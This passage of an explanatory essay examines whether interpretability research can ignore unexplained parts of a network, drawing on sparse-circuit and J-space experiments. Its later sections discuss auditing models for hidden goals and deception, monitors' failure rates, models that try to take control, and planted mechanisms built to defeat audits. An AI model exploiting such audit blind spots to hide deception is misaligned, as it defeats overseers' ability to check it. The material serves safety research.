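His second argument is the stronger one, because a proxy task can only test models that exist. The debugger comparison supports looking more deeply, but it doesn't show that researchers need a complete explanation. Because programmers know which parts of a program they can skip, they can use a debugger on it without having read most of it. Researchers don't yet know whether they can skip the part of a network that their explanations leave out.

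### Deleting the error nodes

Removing the residue is one way to test whether it matters. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) did this for subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used SAEs for the attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. As in an attribution graph, they kept each SAE's error as a separate node. They searched for the nodes with the largest effect on the choice of verb and replaced every other node with its average value.

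About 100 nodes were enough to recover most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for Gemma's. With neurons instead of SAE latents, recovering half the performance took about 1,500 nodes for Pythia and about 50,000 for Gemma. But this comparison favors the SAEs, because a single error node contains a vector of unexplained activity, while a neuron is a single number.

Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did some damage. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. This makes sense because an MLP layer's error affects only what that layer adds, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far and will pass on.

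However, the error nodes weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers removed a few of the most important latents from the full model, it could no longer do the task, even with all the SAE errors left in place. Because the model needed both the latents and the errors, adding up their separate contributions wouldn't give a sensible percentage for either.

A circuit that recovers little of the model's performance can still be informative. The researchers studied a Pythia circuit with only 86 nodes so that they could label them by hand, and it recovered 21% of the performance. Some latents in the circuit detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others carried this information past a clause such as "that the teacher sees". This is a plausible account of part of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain what produces the other 79% of the performance.

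### The J-space study

The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues with a small but influential component comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The researchers wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words if asked. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one token position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

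$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t .$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final layer's output into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. The J-space is the set of vectors that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to.

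To test how much the J-space matters, the researchers took Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations when asked about various concepts and subtracted an average over other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part inside the J-space, built from 16 directions, and a remainder. The part inside accounts for only 6–7% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen item for another, using only one of the two parts. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the new item from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

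The 59% and 5% show how effective the two kinds of direction are at equal strength, not how much each contributes at its natural strength. The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, but in the original vectors the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The J-space also had an advantage in this test because the researchers defined it by its effect on what the model says.

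A test of silent reasoning is more convincing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to use the concept of a spider without naming it. Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 90 prompts of this kind, the researchers used a different method to find a vector for the unspoken concept, then split it as before into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part usually held 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it produced the new concept's answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space part at its original value.

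The researchers also removed J-space activity at its natural strength, deleting the ten most active directions at each token over a range of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and translation and summarization became much worse. But sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected, and the model still wrote fluently.

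An explanation that left out only the J-space part of the concept vectors would have a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), but it would miss most of what determines the model's report. An explanation that kept only the J-space part would capture most of what determines the report, but its FVU would be over 90%. The first explanation has the better FVU even though the second explains more of the report, so the size of the unexplained part isn't enough to tell whether it can be ignored.

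The model still uses the remainder, however. When the researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language was therefore available outside the J-space, and the model used it for routine writing. Subject–verb agreement is probably routine in the same sense, so these results are compatible with the damage that Marks and colleagues caused by deleting error nodes. Whether a remainder can be safely ignored depends on which behavior the explanation is supposed to cover.

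Anthropic's researchers call their method approximate and incomplete, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. An outside researcher, writing at Anthropic's request in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, finds the evidence from silent reasoning compelling and reports reproducing several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The researcher recommends the method for suggesting hypotheses about a model but considers it less useful for confirming them. In the comments, one reader reports using the method to detect when a small Qwen model secretly followed hints. It scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, but the difference was too small to pass the test the reader had set in advance.

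### Ignoring a part without explaining it

The experiments that held the J-space fixed suggest a way to deal with a residue nobody can explain. If a small set of variables almost completely determines an outcome, everything else can affect that outcome only through them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on the dialogue, argued that interpretability should look for such sets because each one rules out a huge number of other influences. Researchers wouldn't need a full account of the mechanism, but the set would have to determine the outcome very precisely. Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable everyday standard and that some cases would need more.

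Rohin Shah replied that researchers looking for circuits were already trying to do this, but couldn't reach 99% with a circuit small enough to be useful, even for one piece of behavior. In the J-space experiments, the remainder's effect on two-step questions fell to 6%, and this result applies only to that task.

### Finding something and ruling it out

Researchers don't need to explain most of a network to discover something in it. If they find signs of a hidden goal and confirm it by experiment, the discovery stands even if they have explained only a tenth of the network. The unexplained part only makes them more likely to miss other things. Greenblatt thought that strong evidence of deception would be much easier to get than strong evidence against it. To get evidence of deception, researchers could, for example, use an explanation to construct situations in which a model tries to take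 control.

Researchers can change a model without explaining all of it if they can test the result. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then switched off the features that a person judged irrelevant to the task, such as those for gender, and the classifier generalized better. They could check this without explaining the rest of the classifier, although such a check covers only the kinds of text they tried.

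Monitoring is less clear-cut. After interviewing Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Wiblin summarized the hope as catching 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, that means catching 81% and missing 19%. A second monitor with the same success rate would reduce the misses to about 4%, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the model's thoughts being easy to put into words, they may miss the same things.

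Ruling out a hidden mechanism is much harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains one, and an audit that never raises false alarms would find it 90% of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\% .$$

An audit that would find it half the time lowers the chance to 5.3%, and one that would find it 99.9% of the time lowers the chance to 0.01%. Shlegeris argued that there is probably no single threshold, because the evidence for safety gets stronger as the share explained increases.

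The chance of finding a mechanism depends on how many parts of the network carry traces of it, as well as on the share of the network explained. If researchers understood a random half of a model's parts, and a mechanism left recognizable traces in 20 parts, the chance of missing every trace would be about one in a million. If it left a trace in only one part, the chance would be one in two. In practice, the understood parts aren't a random sample. Researchers tend to understand simple parts first, so a mechanism that is rarely active or hard to describe is more likely than average to be in the parts left unexplained.

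Even a complete explanation of a network might not show whether it is deceptive. Greenblatt imagined translating a whole network into an enormous program in which every variable made sense. The parts could still interact in unforeseen ways and together carry out a deceptive plan. He doubted that interpretability would ever lower his estimate of the chance of deception by more than a factor of ten, which is about the reduction that the audit with a 90% success rate would justify.

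The pragmatic approach would be to test audits on models known to contain a hidden mechanism, but Shlegeris saw a problem with this too. If the people who plant the mechanism can use only simple training methods, it may be much easier to find than one that arose naturally. If they can use any method, they can design it to defeat the audit, and it may be harder to find than a natural one. He didn't see how to design a test that avoided both problems.
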